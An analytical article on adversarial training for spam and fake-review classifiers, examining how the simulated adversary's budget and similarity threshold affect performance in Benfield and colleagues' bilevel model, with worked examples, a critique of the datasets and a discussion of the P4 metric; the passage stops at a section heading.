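# Adversary budget and realism in adversarial training: how many instances are modified, how far they may move, and what this does to performance

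## Training a classifier against a simulated adversary

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, using patterns found in labelled examples. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for people who will try to fool it. The trainer simulates an attacker by altering some of the training examples, keeps their correct labels, and trains the classifier on the altered and unaltered examples together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists the method among three kinds of defence that have held up against such attacks, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. The results depend heavily on the strength of the simulated attacker, which is set by how many training examples the attacker may alter and how far each may move from its original.

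### Why mail changes once a filter is in use

Most machine learning assumes that new data will resemble the training data. Spam breaks this assumption because spammers change their messages in response to the filters in use. Simple filters based on the words in a message worked well at first. Then spammers began to insert words typical of legitimate mail and to break up suspicious words with punctuation, and when filters caught those tricks, spammers found new ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave an early formal treatment of this problem.

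Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, collected examples of words that spammers disguised to get past filters. One is the spelling "v.ia.g.ra". Another has meaningless HTML comments inserted in the middle of the word, so that the recipient sees "click" while a filter searching the raw text finds only fragments. Some filters then stripped out the junk before scanning and counted its presence as another sign of spam.

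Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on. Only some of the shift in spam is a reaction to filters. Scams and products also go in and out of fashion. Fawcett points out that "nigeria" was not a strong sign of spam before the bank-transfer scam of that name, and that a flood of advertisements for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards appeared in April 2003 and soon disappeared. No filter provoked those episodes, and simulating an evasive spammer would not have predicted them. At best, a simulation can predict the changes spammers make in response to the filter, because the filter is known. Dalvi and colleagues also think methods that merely track drifting data are insufficient, because these methods let the data change over time but don't model how the change depends on the classifier.

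Language models have made rewording easy. *AURA* (2026), a paper on detecting email threats, cites tests on phishing emails that a language model had rephrased. The F1 score of Gmail's filter fell from 0.968 to 0.888, and that of the open-source filter SpamAssassin fell from 0.958 to 0.877. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a filter catches most of the bad mail and most of what it flags is bad. Because the emails were rephrased for an experiment, these figures measure how fragile the filters are, not how much real spam has changed. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Wei Hao of Columbia University, lead author of a study of AI-written malicious email, says that attackers use AI mainly to evade spam filters and to remove errors and typos.

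The traditional remedy is to wait until the filter fails and then rebuild it by hand. Dalvi and colleagues proposed predicting the spammer's response in advance. They start with an ordinary filter trained on unmodified mail. For each spam message that this filter would catch, they compute the least costly set of changes that would get the message through, and they assume that the spammer makes those changes whenever they cost less than the spammer gains. They then build the filter that performs best on mail altered in this way. The cost limits how far the spammer will alter a message, since a message that is too heavily disguised sells nothing. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, describe this cost as a lower response rate.

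All of this concerns evasion, in which the adversary alters the data that reach a classifier already in use. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe a poisoning attack in which the attacker creates spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages, labeled as spam, learns to treat ordinary words as suspicious and blocks so much legitimate mail that it becomes useless. A spammer attempting evasion may insert the same words, but into messages sent to a filter that has already been trained, to get them delivered. Adversarial training also puts altered messages into the training set, but the learner alters them to prepare the classifier for evasion.

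### The learner, the adversary and the two settings

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) models training as a game between a learner, who trains the classifier, and an adversary, who alters data so that the classifier mislabels it. The learner divides the training set into static data, which the adversary cannot change, and m instances that the adversary controls. The number m is the adversary's budget. Each of these instances begins as a real message, which the adversary may rewrite as long as its similarity to the original stays at or above a threshold δ. The learner then looks for the classifier with the smallest total loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) on the static and modified data together, assuming that the adversary sees the classifier before responding. This structure is called a bilevel model.

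The higher δ is, the less freedom the adversary has. Work on neural networks usually follows the opposite convention, limiting the adversary by a perturbation radius, the largest distance permitted, so a higher value means more freedom.

If m is too low, the static data dominate and the result hardly differs from the baseline, which is the same kind of classifier trained without a simulated adversary. If m is too high, the learner fits the simulated messages at the expense of the real ones. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) presented a forerunner of the 2025 model, in which the adversary generated extra spam or fake reviews. Generating large amounts mostly gave the worst classifiers. Benfield and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having so much influence that the data no longer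 reflected reality.

The threshold can also be set too high or too low. If it is close to its maximum, even an ordinary rewording is ruled out, so the learner trains against smaller changes than spammers really make. If it is too low, nothing keeps the message readable, because the simulated adversary's only objective is to get past the filter. In a small test by Benfield and colleagues, a string of meaningless letters did this better than a readable rewording of a scam email. They also consider the opposite extreme, in which the simulated spam becomes identical to legitimate mail, so it evades every filter but no longer carries the spammer's message. Modified data are realistic if a real adversary could produce them and they would still serve that adversary's purpose. A learner is overly pessimistic if training against a stronger adversary than it will meet makes it perform worse on real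 data.

Some evidence suggests that a simulated adversary, at least one that computes its best reply, is more often too strong than too weak. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and none had used optimisation. But the sample would not include attacks that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate, so the study cannot rule out cleverer attackers.

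The right strength for the simulated adversary also depends on when the classifier will be used. In their 2024 experiments on email, Benfield and colleagues trained on the oldest messages and tested on each later year separately. Up to 2001, their classifiers generally performed somewhat worse than an ordinary one, and the noticeable gains came in later years. This would be expected if real spam took time to move as far as the simulated spam had.

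### A worked example

Suppose a filter gives each message a suspicion score and blocks every message above a cut-off. Scores of legitimate mail follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and scores of spam follow N(4,1). Spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and blocking a legitimate message is as bad as letting spam through. The best cut-off is halfway between the means, at 2, and the filter gets 2.3% of messages wrong. Once the filter is in use, spammers tone down their messages, and the scores of real spam shift to N(3,1).

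The actual shift of 1 is unknown during training, so the learner trains on spam that a simulated adversary has moved down by some distance r, which puts the cut-off at t = (4 − r)/2. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The filter wrongly blocks a share 1 − Φ(t) of legitimate mail and lets through a share Φ(t − 3) of the real, shifted spam. The average error is half the sum of these shares.

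| Simulated change to the training spam | Cut-off | Legitimate mail blocked | Real spam let through | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (r = 0) | 2.00 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| all moved by 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| all moved by 2 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| all moved by 3 | 0.50 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 15.7% |
| half moved by 2 | 1.33 | 9.2% | 4.7% | 7.0% |

With no simulated adversary, the error rises from 2.3% to 9.1%, and missed spam accounts for the whole increase. Guessing the shift correctly reduces the error to 6.7%, the lowest any cut-off can achieve here, because the two kinds of mail now overlap more than they did. Overestimating the shift by 1 gives the same 9.1% error as not preparing, but the mistakes are now mainly legitimate mail marked as spam. At r = 3, the error is much higher than with no simulated adversary. Before spammers move, even the correct guess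 does worse than the baseline, because its cut-off of 1.5 gives an error of about 3.7% against the old spam, compared with 2.3%.

The distance r stands in for the freedom that the similarity threshold allows. To bring in the budget, let the adversary move only half of the training spam, by 2, while the other half stays static. The training spam is now a mixture of N(4,1) and N(2,1), and the best cut-off is the score at which this mixture is exactly as dense as legitimate mail. That condition works out as

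1 = ½·e^(4t − 8) + ½·e^(2t − 2),

which gives t ≈ 1.33 and an average error of about 7.0% on the real, shifted spam. So an adversary that moves its messages twice as far as real spammers do is nearly harmless to the learner if it controls only half of them. Moving about a third of the spam by 2 gives a cut-off of 1.5, the same as moving all of it by 1. The smaller budget softens even the wild overestimate of r = 3, where moving half the spam gives an error of 7.7% instead of 15.7%. A value for one setting therefore means little without the other, and an experiment that varies the budget at a single fixed threshold has found the best budget for that threshold only.

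The assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally bad is doubtful for email. Fawcett argues that blocking a legitimate message is usually far worse than delivering a piece of spam, and uses a ratio of ten to one in one of his calculations. With that ratio, and with all the training spam moved by r, the best cut-off becomes (4 − r)/2 + ln(10)/(4 − r), or 2.58, 2.27, 2.15 and 2.80 for r = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The filter gets stricter up to r = 2 and then more lenient at r = 3, where the simulated spam is so close to legitimate mail that catching it would mean blocking too many good messages. The best cut-off therefore lets most of the simulated spam pass, and the resulting filter misses 42% of the real, shifted spam, against 34% for the baseline.

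Kantarcioglu and colleagues found a similar extreme in their simulations. They also model the good and bad classes as bell curves, but with six attributes and with the adversary moving first. When false alarms are penalized much more heavily than misses and the adversary can disguise instances without penalty, their classifier ends up passing most instances, both good and bad. Over-pessimism can thus make a filter too strict or too lax, depending on how heavily each type of mistake is penalized.

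These figures follow from assumed bell curves and an assumed shift of 1, so they illustrate how the settings work but are not evidence about real filters. Real mail is also harder to simulate. In the example, each message has a single score, which evasive spam can only lower, so the simulation can get the distance wrong but not the direction. In their 2025 experiments, Benfield and colleagues represent each message by 512 numbers, so a simulated adversary can move a message the right distance but towards something no spammer would write. Limiting the movement limits the damage, but it makes the data realistic only if the measure of similarity is related to what the message means.

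## The constrained game between learner and adversary

The 2025 model represents each message as a list of q numbers, x, and the classifier as a list of q weights, w. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the message's score, w·x, which the classifier converts into a probability that the message is spam:

σ(w,x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)).

The classifier is ordinary logistic regression, so a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and higher scores correspond to higher probabilities. Benfield and colleagues keep the classifier simple and put the complexity into its training data.

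### Two objectives and a constraint

Label spam 1 and legitimate mail 0. The loss L on a message is −log σ if the message is spam and −log(1 − σ) if it is legitimate, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The learner has n static messages D_1, …, D_n with labels γ_i, and the adversary controls m messages X_1, …, X_m with true labels y_i. The learner wants to minimise the total loss on both:

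F(w,X) = Σ L(σ(w,D_i), γ_i) + Σ L(σ(w,X_i), y_i).

The adversary also minimises a loss, but only on its own messages and with the labels reversed:

f(w,X) = Σ L(σ(w,X_i), 1 − y_i).

Suppose the classifier gives a spam message a spam probability of 0.9. The learner's loss on it is 0.11 and the adversary's is 2.30. If the adversary rewrites the message so that the probability drops to 0.2, the learner's loss rises to 1.61 and the adversary's falls to 0.22. At a probability of 0.5 both losses are 0.69, so an adversary needs a loss below 0.69 to get past a filter that blocks everything above 0.5. Benfield and colleagues report that their readable rewording of a scam email evaded detection, but its adversary's loss of 0.869 corresponds to a spam probability of 0.58, so this filter would have blocked it. Their string of meaningless letters, with a loss of 0.443, has a probability of 0.36 and does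 get through.

The similarity threshold enters as one constraint for each modified message:

g_i(X_i) = δ − d(X_i, X_i⁰) ≤ 0.

Here X_i⁰ is the original message and d measures similarity, in this case cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The general model allows any similarity measure that varies smoothly, and predictors other than classifiers. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) uses the model to predict quantities instead of classes.

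The effect of the budget depends on how F weights its two sums. In the main text of the 2025 article, F is a plain sum, so 2 modified messages in a training set of 2,000 contribute 2 of the 2,000 terms. The appendix, which lists the derivatives for the algorithm, divides the static sum by n and the modified sum by m, and adds a penalty on large weights. With this averaging, the modified messages make up half of the total weight no matter how few there are, and with m = 2 each counts as much as 999 static messages. A larger budget therefore gives the adversary more influence under the plain sum, but mainly spreads a fixed influence over more messages under the averages.

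### The order of play

The learner moves first and fixes w. The adversary sees w and chooses a best reply from the set

S(w) = all X that minimise f(w,X) subject to g_i(X_i) ≤ 0 for every i.

The learner anticipates this and solves

min over w of max over X in S(w) of F(w,X).

For any given weights, the learner works out the adversary's best replies and assumes the adversary will choose the one that hurts the learner most. The learner then looks for the weights that make this worst case least bad.

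The learner leads because a filter is already running when spammers start editing their messages. When the adversary leads, as in the game of Kantarcioglu and colleagues, it has to commit to its changes while guessing how the learner will respond. In their 2024 article, Benfield and colleagues justify having the learner move first by assuming that it is likely to make the classifier public. This assumption is generous to the adversary, because spammers can usually test messages against a filter but rarely see its weights.

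The maximum over S(w) makes the model pessimistic, which only matters when the adversary has several equally good replies. Suppose that under weights A the adversary has two best replies, which would give the learner losses of 5 and 9, and that under weights B it has a single best reply, which would give a loss of 7. An optimistic learner chooses A because it assumes the adversary will break the tie in the learner's favour, while a pessimistic learner assumes a loss of 9 under A and chooses B. Optimism can be reasonable in models of poisoning, where the learner is the follower and has no particular wish to harm the attacker, but a spammer has no reason to help the filter. Pessimism makes the problem harder to solve. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes it as effectively a three-level task, since the solver must also track which of the follower's best replies is worst for the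 leader.

AIhub's *enhancing ai robustness for more secure and reliable systems* (2023) describes adversarial training as traditionally a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The defender minimises classification error and the adversary maximises it. The article also reports on a newer formulation in which the two pursue different objectives. Brückner and Scheffer, who proposed an earlier pessimistic model in 2011, argued that zero-sum models tend to be overly pessimistic because real adversaries are not purely destructive. A fraudster, for example, wants to profit from stolen account details rather than to raise the filter's error rate. Benfield and colleagues accept this argument and give the adversary its own objective.

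For the email application, though, the adversary's separate objective changes very little. A modified spam message affects F and f only through its score, and lowering the score always reduces the adversary's loss and increases the learner's. Each message also has its own constraint, so lowering one score doesn't limit how far the adversary can lower the others. The adversary's best reply is therefore also the permitted reply that is worst for the learner. Any two best replies give each message the same score and the learner the same loss, so taking the pessimistic maximum over them makes no difference. The learner would have exactly the same problem to solve if the adversary simply maximised F, even though the two losses don't sum to a constant (in the example above, they add up to 2.41 before the rewrite and 1.83 after it).

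This was not true of the 2024 model, in which the adversary drew all its messages from one distribution that it controlled. Changing the distribution to improve one message could make another worse, and that trade could be worthwhile under one objective but not the other. Pessimism could also matter in the constrained model if the adversary had goals besides evasion, such as keeping a message persuasive.

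### Several best replies and a non-convex region

The standard way to solve a bilevel problem is to replace the follower's problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. These are equations and inequalities that hold, under mild assumptions, wherever no small permitted change would improve the follower's result. They identify best replies reliably if the follower's problem is convex, roughly meaning that the objective is bowl-shaped and a straight line between two permitted points stays within the permitted region. In a non-convex problem, a point can satisfy the conditions and still be far from the best reply, so the learner could prepare for something the adversary would never do. Brückner and Scheffer avoided this by adding a quadratic penalty for moving data to the adversary's objective, which makes the problem convex and leaves only one best reply.

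Benfield and colleagues use two propositions to show that their model lacks these convenient properties. According to Proposition 1, the adversary has several best replies. The classifier uses only a message's score, so the adversary can reduce one entry and compensate in another. With weights (2, 1), for example, the messages (1, 4) and (3, 0) both score 6. The proof starts from a message that minimises the adversary's loss without any constraint, then sets the threshold low enough to permit both that message and its altered version. Under logistic loss no such message exists, because a lower score is always better for the adversary and scores have no lower limit. The conclusion still holds, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. When a best reply has a score of 0, doubling every entry gives another best reply with the same score and the same similarity to the original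 message.

The permitted region is non-convex (Proposition 2). For example, if the original message is (1, 1) and the threshold is −0.32, the messages (−2, 1) and (1, −2) are both allowed because each has a cosine similarity of −0.316 to the original. Their midpoint, (−0.5, −0.5), is not allowed because it points in the opposite direction from the original and so has a similarity of −1.

The example depends on the threshold being negative, and so does the proof in the article, which uses messages that point away from the original. With a positive threshold, the permitted region is a cone around the original, and a line between any two points in it stays inside. At a threshold of 0.9, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are both allowed, and their midpoint is even more similar to (1, 1) than they are. Benfield and colleagues used thresholds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 in their experiments. The adversary's logistic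 loss is also convex in X, so the adversary's problem was convex at every setting they tested. Proposition 2 is therefore a reason to reject the KKT route for negative thresholds, but not for these experiments. A different similarity measure could well make the problem nonconvex too. The benefit of their method is that it can be applied without checking for convexity.

### Turning the game into equations

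The method starts from the value function φ(w), the lowest loss the adversary can achieve against weights w. The adversary's best replies are the permitted X for which f(w,X) ≤ φ(w), whether or not the problem is convex. Benfield and colleagues use this description to derive conditions that hold at a locally optimal w under some technical assumptions. In these conditions, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the variable in its subscript.

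∇_w F(w,X) = 0

With the modified messages held fixed, no small change in the weights reduces the learner's loss.

∇_X f(w,X) + ∇g(X)ᵀβ̂ = 0

At a solution, no small permitted change to the messages reduces the adversary's loss. This is the KKT condition for the adversary's problem, used here as a necessary condition for a solution rather than as the definition of a best reply.

∇_X F(w,X) − λ∇_X f(w,X) − ∇g(X)ᵀβ = 0

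This pessimistic condition means that, among replies that serve the adversary equally well, no small change would make things worse for the learner. In the email application, where the pessimistic maximum is redundant, the condition adds nothing, because any point that satisfies the adversary's condition also satisfies this one with λ = 0 and β = β̂.

The multipliers λ, β and β̂ measure how strongly each constraint affects the solution. They can't be negative, and those for the similarity constraints must be zero unless the constraint is tight. If the threshold is 0.9 and a modified message has a similarity of 0.95, the constraint has slack of 0.05 and its multipliers are zero. At a similarity of exactly 0.9, they may be positive.

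Rules of the form "both numbers are at least zero and one of them is zero" are awkward for an equation solver. The Fischer-Burmeister function turns each one into a single equation:

ϑ(a,b) = √(a² + b²) − a − b.

The function equals zero exactly when the rule holds. In the model, a is the multiplier and b is the slack. For a = 0 and b = 3 it gives 3 − 0 − 3 = 0. For a = 2 and b = 3, where neither is zero, it gives −1.39, and for a = −1 and b = 0 it gives 2. The function has a kink where both are zero, so it has no ordinary derivative there. *Levenberg-Marquardt method and partial exact penalty parameter selection in bilevel optimization* (2021) smooths the function slightly to remove the kink, whereas Benfield and colleagues keep the original function and use a generalised derivative.

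The game is now a single system of equations, Φ(z) = 0, where z contains the weights, the modified messages and the multipliers. With messages of 512 numbers and m = 2, the system has 1,541 unknowns and 2,565 equations. (The article says that the equations outnumber the unknowns by m, but its own counts give a difference of m times q, here 1,024.) Each further message the adversary controls adds 514 unknowns and 1,026 equations, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the adversary's budget.

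### The Levenberg-Marquardt iteration

A system with more equations than unknowns may have no exact solution, so the algorithm instead tries to make the total squared error, ½‖Φ(z)‖², as small as it can. At each iteration it finds a step d by solving

(JᵀJ + vI)d = −JᵀΦ(z),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of Φ, I is the identity matrix and v is a small positive number. If v were zero, d would be the Gauss-Newton step, which is the best possible step when all the equations are linear. A larger v makes the step shorter and turns it towards the direction in which the error falls fastest. The algorithm ties v to the current error, up to a limit, so it takes cautious steps while the error is large and bolder ones as it approaches a solution.

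The algorithm takes the full step if that reduces the squared error by a set factor. Otherwise it checks whether d points downhill, replaces it with the steepest downhill direction if not, and shortens the step until the error falls enough. In the experiments, the search over w starts from the weights of the ordinary logistic regression. The adversary's messages start as real training messages, which also serve as the originals for the similarity constraint. Giving the adversary different messages therefore changes both the problem and the starting point of the search.

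Benfield and colleagues add an early stopping rule to the standard algorithm. After a minimum number of iterations, the search ends as soon as one iteration fails to shrink the error by more than a set proportion. This saves time when progress has stalled, but the algorithm may then return weights from a point where the equations do not hold.

### What a stationary point guarantees

A point that satisfies all the conditions is called stationary. If the theorem behind the conditions applies, every locally optimal w is part of a stationary point, but the w at a stationary point may be only locally optimal, or not even that. The algorithm may also fail to reach a stationary point. For example, the equations x = 1 and x = 1.2 have no common solution, so a search that minimises the squared error stops at x = 1.1, where neither equation holds.

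A more basic difficulty with the cosine constraint is that, at an exact solution, every modified message lies on the classifier's boundary, with a spam probability of one half. This follows from taking the dot product of the adversary's condition with the modified message X_i. Scaling a message vector does not change its cosine similarity, so the constraint term vanishes, leaving w·X_i = 0.

For almost any other choice of weights, the adversary has no best reply. If some permitted version of a spam message has a negative score, the adversary can keep multiplying all its entries by ten, lowering the score without limit. If every permitted version has a positive score, the adversary can keep shrinking the message towards zero without reaching a minimum. A best reply exists only when the lowest permitted score is exactly zero. The theorem assumes that a slight change in the weights changes the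 worst best reply only slightly. That assumption fails here, because a slight change can leave the adversary with no best reply.

*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* gives conditions that guarantee a pessimistic problem has a solution. One is that the permitted region is bounded, but a cone is unbounded. Requiring each modified message to keep its original length would give the adversary a best reply to every choice of weights, though that alone would not make the learner's problem easy. Wiesemann, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2013), in *Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, had already given conditions for a solution to exist in a related class of problems. Guan, Sow and colleagues (2025), in *AdaProx*, found almost no methods with proven convergence for nonlinear pessimistic problems.

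The resulting classifier can still be useful. Wherever the algorithm stops, it outputs logistic regression weights that can be tested on new data. A good test result shows that the weights work well, but not that they solve the game. When performance changes with m or δ, the cause could be either the change in the adversary's power or a change in where the algorithm stopped.

### The data and the split by year

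Benfield and colleagues tested the model on two collections of dated text. They sorted each by date, trained on the earliest 2,000 items and divided the rest by year into separate test sets. Each classifier is therefore tested only on data later than its training data, as a real filter would be, and the yearly sets show how its performance changes over time. They used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each text into its 512 numbers. They measured movement by cosine similarity because BERT places words with similar meanings at small angles to one another.

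The TREC email collection is named after NIST's Text Retrieval Conference, where researchers used the messages to compare spam filters. It contains 68,338 legitimate and spam emails. The 2025 article describes them as the conference's 2006 data, covering 1993 to 2006. The 2024 article gives the same total but describes a combination of the 2006 and 2007 data, running to 2007. If the 2025 article is referring to the conference's public English collection, its description can't be complete, because Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* lists only 37,822 messages in that collection.

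Cormack's account also reveals a serious problem with the split by year. The organisers gathered about 14,000 messages from the web, nearly all of them legitimate, which kept their original dates. Most of the spam came from a separate set of about 22,000 messages, all collected in May 2006, according to Cormack's summary of the same project, *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007). The organisers paired each of these with a legitimate message and altered the spam's header so that it seemed to have reached the same recipient during the same period. They also replaced names and addresses in the text and removed giveaways such as incorrect daylight saving times. This suited their purpose of comparing filters on a realistic stream of mail, but it means that roughly nine in ten of the spam messages in that collection have invented dates, and that "early" and "late" spam come from the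 same month.

Benfield and colleagues found that the ordinary classifier generally got worse from year to year on TREC, which they attribute to spammers changing their approach. But re-dated spam is not evidence of such a change, and changes in legitimate mail over the years could alone have made an old classifier less accurate. The same doubt applies to the later-year gains in the 2024 experiments. It is unclear how many of the 68,338 emails are re-dated. Spam makes up two thirds of Cormack's English collection but only 20.7% to 39.4% of the yearly test sets, so the sources must have been combined or filtered in some way.

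The second collection has 3,185,845 Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014, some labelled fake. The 2025 experiments stop at 2012 to save computation. Nobody can tell for certain from the text alone whether a review is fake, so the labels must rely on other information. *Spam Review Detection through Behavioral and Linguistic Approaches* (2020), a thesis on Amazon reviews from the line of research that supplied the data, identifies fake reviews using a spam score calculated from 13 features of reviewer behaviour. The labels were probably made this way, in which case a classifier that reads only the text is learning to predict that score. The ordinary classifier's performance did not steadily decline on this collection, and Benfield and colleagues suggest that fake reviewers may have adapted less than spammers. Applying one fixed scoring rule to every year might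 also have kept the task fairly stable.

### Measuring performance with P4

Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is much larger than the other, and F1 only partly fixes this because it ignores correctly recognised legitimate mail. Benfield and colleagues use P4 instead, which Sitarz (2022), in *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach*, built from four proportions:

- the share of flagged messages that are spam (precision)
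- the share of spam that the filter flags (recall)
- the share of legitimate mail that it lets through (specificity)
- the share of passed messages that are legitimate (negative predictive value)

P4 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if any one of them is low. Write TP for caught spam, TN for legitimate mail let through, FP for legitimate mail blocked and FN for missed spam. Then

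P4 = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)·(FP + FN)).

One of Sitarz's examples, put in terms of email, has 9,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. The filter catches 8,991 of the spam messages but also blocks 950 of the legitimate ones. Its F1 of 0.95 looks excellent, but its P4 is 0.17 because only 5% of legitimate mail arrives.

Spam was the minority class in all the TREC test sets, so F1 would have misled in a different way there. A filter that marks everything as spam has an F1 of 0.34 when 20.7% of the mail is spam and 0.57 when 39.4% is, so it would appear to improve between two such years without learning anything. Its P4 would be zero in both years.

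P4 also depends on the mix of classes. A filter that correctly handles 90% of spam and 90% of legitimate mail has a P4 of 0.86 in the first of those years and 0.90 in the second. It is therefore safer to compare classifiers on the same year's mail than to compare one classifier across years. P4 treats blocked legitimate mail and missed spam as equally bad, so it can't show whether a classifier raised its score by making more of the mistakes that Fawcett counted as ten times worse.

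## The number of instances the adversary may modify

In the constrained game, a larger budget m lets the adversary start from more messages, which makes the simulated attack more varied. If the learner's loss is a plain sum, as in the main text of the 2025 article, a larger m also gives the attack more weight in training. The appendix averages the loss of the modified group separately, so that group always has half of the total weight, regardless of m.

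### Summed and averaged losses

The condition ∇_w F = 0 shows what the choice between the two losses does to the classifier. Each message pulls on the weights in proportion to its prediction error times its vector. At an exact solution every modified spam message has a spam probability of one half, so its error is also one half, and the combined pull of the group is

½(X_1 + … + X_m) under the sum, or ½(X_1 + … + X_m)/m under the averages.

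The first expression grows as the adversary gets more messages, provided they have something in common. The second keeps what the messages share and dilutes what is specific to each. If the adversary's only message is an advertisement for cheap watches, the averages place half of the total weight on recognising that one advertisement. With ten different messages, more of the weight is on what disguised spam has in common, which is more likely to help with new mail.

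Benfield and colleagues probably used the averages in their 2025 experiments, because the derivatives they list for the algorithm are based on them. Their regression article, which adapts the same model, also defines the learner's loss with averages, this time in the main text. If the classification experiments did use averages, then varying m did not change the adversary's weight, and the results show the effect of variety among the modified instances.

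The 2024 article contains a less serious mismatch. Benfield and colleagues sum the losses and their first derivatives but average some of the second derivatives. The algorithm solves equations that contain only first derivatives, and it uses the second derivatives to help choose its steps. An error in the second derivatives could slow the search or lead it to a different solution, but it would not change which points are solutions. The amount of simulated spam in the 2024 experiments therefore does determine how much weight that spam gets.

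Averaging can also change the cut-off simply by giving spam more weight. Suppose that 30% of the static mail is spam and that the adversary holds only spam. Half of the total weight is then on the adversary's spam and another 15% on the static spam, which raises spam's share from 30% to 65%. In the earlier example, where scores follow N(0,1) for legitimate mail and N(4,1) for spam, this lowers the best cut-off from 2.21 to 1.85 even if the adversary changes nothing. The learner would choose the same cut-off if spam kept its 30% share and every spam score dropped by 0.85. Extra weight on spam can therefore clearly be mistaken for preparation against evasion, although these numbers are only a rough guide because a handful of messages would not reproduce the whole bell curve.

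This effect is much smaller under the plain sum. Adding 150 spam messages to a training set of 600 spam and 1,400 legitimate ones moves the cut-off only from 2.21 to 2.16. An experiment can also avoid the problem by keeping the two classes balanced. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes a test that varies the percentage of adversarial malware in the training data and removes existing samples to maintain that balance. This prevents the detector from flagging more files merely because malware has become more common in the training data.

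### Generated spam in the 2024 experiments

In the 2024 model the adversary generates new messages instead of editing existing ones, and the learner keeps all the originals. Benfield and colleagues represented each email or review by 1,000 ones and zeros, which record whether it contains each of the 1,000 most common words in the training set, leaving out words such as "the". For every word, the adversary chooses a steepness α and a cut-off β. The generator draws a random number z between 0 and 1 for each word in each message and computes

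t(z, α, β) = (tanh(α(z − β)) + 1) / 2.

When α is large, the result is almost 0 if z is below β and almost 1 if z is above it. With β = 0.7, for example, the word appears in about 30% of the generated messages. The adversary evades the filter by changing these frequencies, with no limit on how far. It also sets each word's frequency separately. Real spam that contains "account" may often contain "bank" as well, but the generator cannot reproduce such links.

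The adversary chooses 2,000 numbers regardless of how many messages it generates. Unlike in the 2025 model, a larger budget therefore adds no unknowns to the system of equations, which has 3,001 unknowns and 5,000 equations at every budget.

Benfield and colleagues generated data equal to 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 12.5%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set. If 600 of the 2,000 training emails were spam, this would add 30 to 150 messages, which would make up 1.5% to 7% of the enlarged training set.

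Either 5% or 7.5% worked best on both collections. On the TREC emails, 25% gave the worst results in every year except 2003. On the Amazon reviews, 20% gave the worst results in every year except 2004, so the harm did not simply increase with the amount. The best amounts were at the bottom of the tested range, so 2% or 3% might have done even better.

The results by year support Benfield and colleagues' view that modifying large numbers of instances detaches the training data from reality. On Amazon, as on TREC, the gains came late. The adversarially trained classifiers matched the ordinary one or did worse in 2004 and 2005, then consistently beat it. Large budgets mostly did not catch up with small ones in the later years, and 25% was still the worst choice on TREC in the last years of the collection. They should have caught up if their only problem were that they prepared the classifier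 too early for changes still to come. A more likely explanation is that much of the generated spam resembled no real spam from any year, so it was useful only in small amounts.

The comparison with Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model, which penalises the adversary for moving data, also depends on the budget. On TREC, the new model beat the older one at one or more of the seven amounts in each year from 2003. On Amazon, the older model won at every amount from 2004 to 2006, and from 2007 the new model matched or beat it at one or more amounts each year. A learner who has to choose the amount in advance can't be sure of choosing one at which the new model wins. The Amazon results from 2012 to 2014 are stronger evidence, because the new model won at all seven amounts.

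### Sensitivity to the generator's starting point

Besides the budget, the starting values of β and ζ affected the results. Benfield and colleagues found their model highly sensitive to the starting values of β. The most consistent method was to start the generator with the word frequencies of a random sample of real messages, so that the adversary would modify existing data rather than invent it. Even then, five random samples at a budget of 5% produced visibly different classifiers. For ζ, whose square is the multiplier λ in the pessimistic condition, they tried several powers of ten as starting values at a budget of 12.5% and found no clear pattern.

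The algorithm reached its target accuracy in every run that Benfield and colleagues plotted, so failure to converge does not explain this sensitivity. Different starting points must instead have led to different solutions of the same equations. On Amazon, the algorithm took longer to converge with larger budgets, while on TREC the budget had no clear effect on speed.

The shape of the generator makes this likely. Benfield and colleagues start α at 1,000. At that steepness, a small change in β affects a word in a given message only if the random number z is within about 0.01 of β. Everywhere else the slope is practically zero, so the adversary's equations hold whatever the word's frequency, and nothing pushes the search to change it. If β is not too close to 0 or 1, the chance that none of a word's random numbers is close enough to matter is about 55% with 30 generated messages and about 5%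 with 150. A small budget may therefore have kept much of the simulated spam close to the real messages it started from, while a larger one gave the adversary more weight and more words it could change. The sweep can't separate these effects.

As printed, the recipe for the starting values sets β to the share of sampled messages that contain the word, but in the generator's formula, β is the share that do not. A word found in 5% of the sample would therefore initially appear in 95% of the generated messages. This may be an error only in the article. If the program had the same error, the simulated spam would have started out full of rare words, and we could learn little from the poor results at high budgets about how much realistic spam a learner should add.

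### One to ten modified messages in the 2025 experiments

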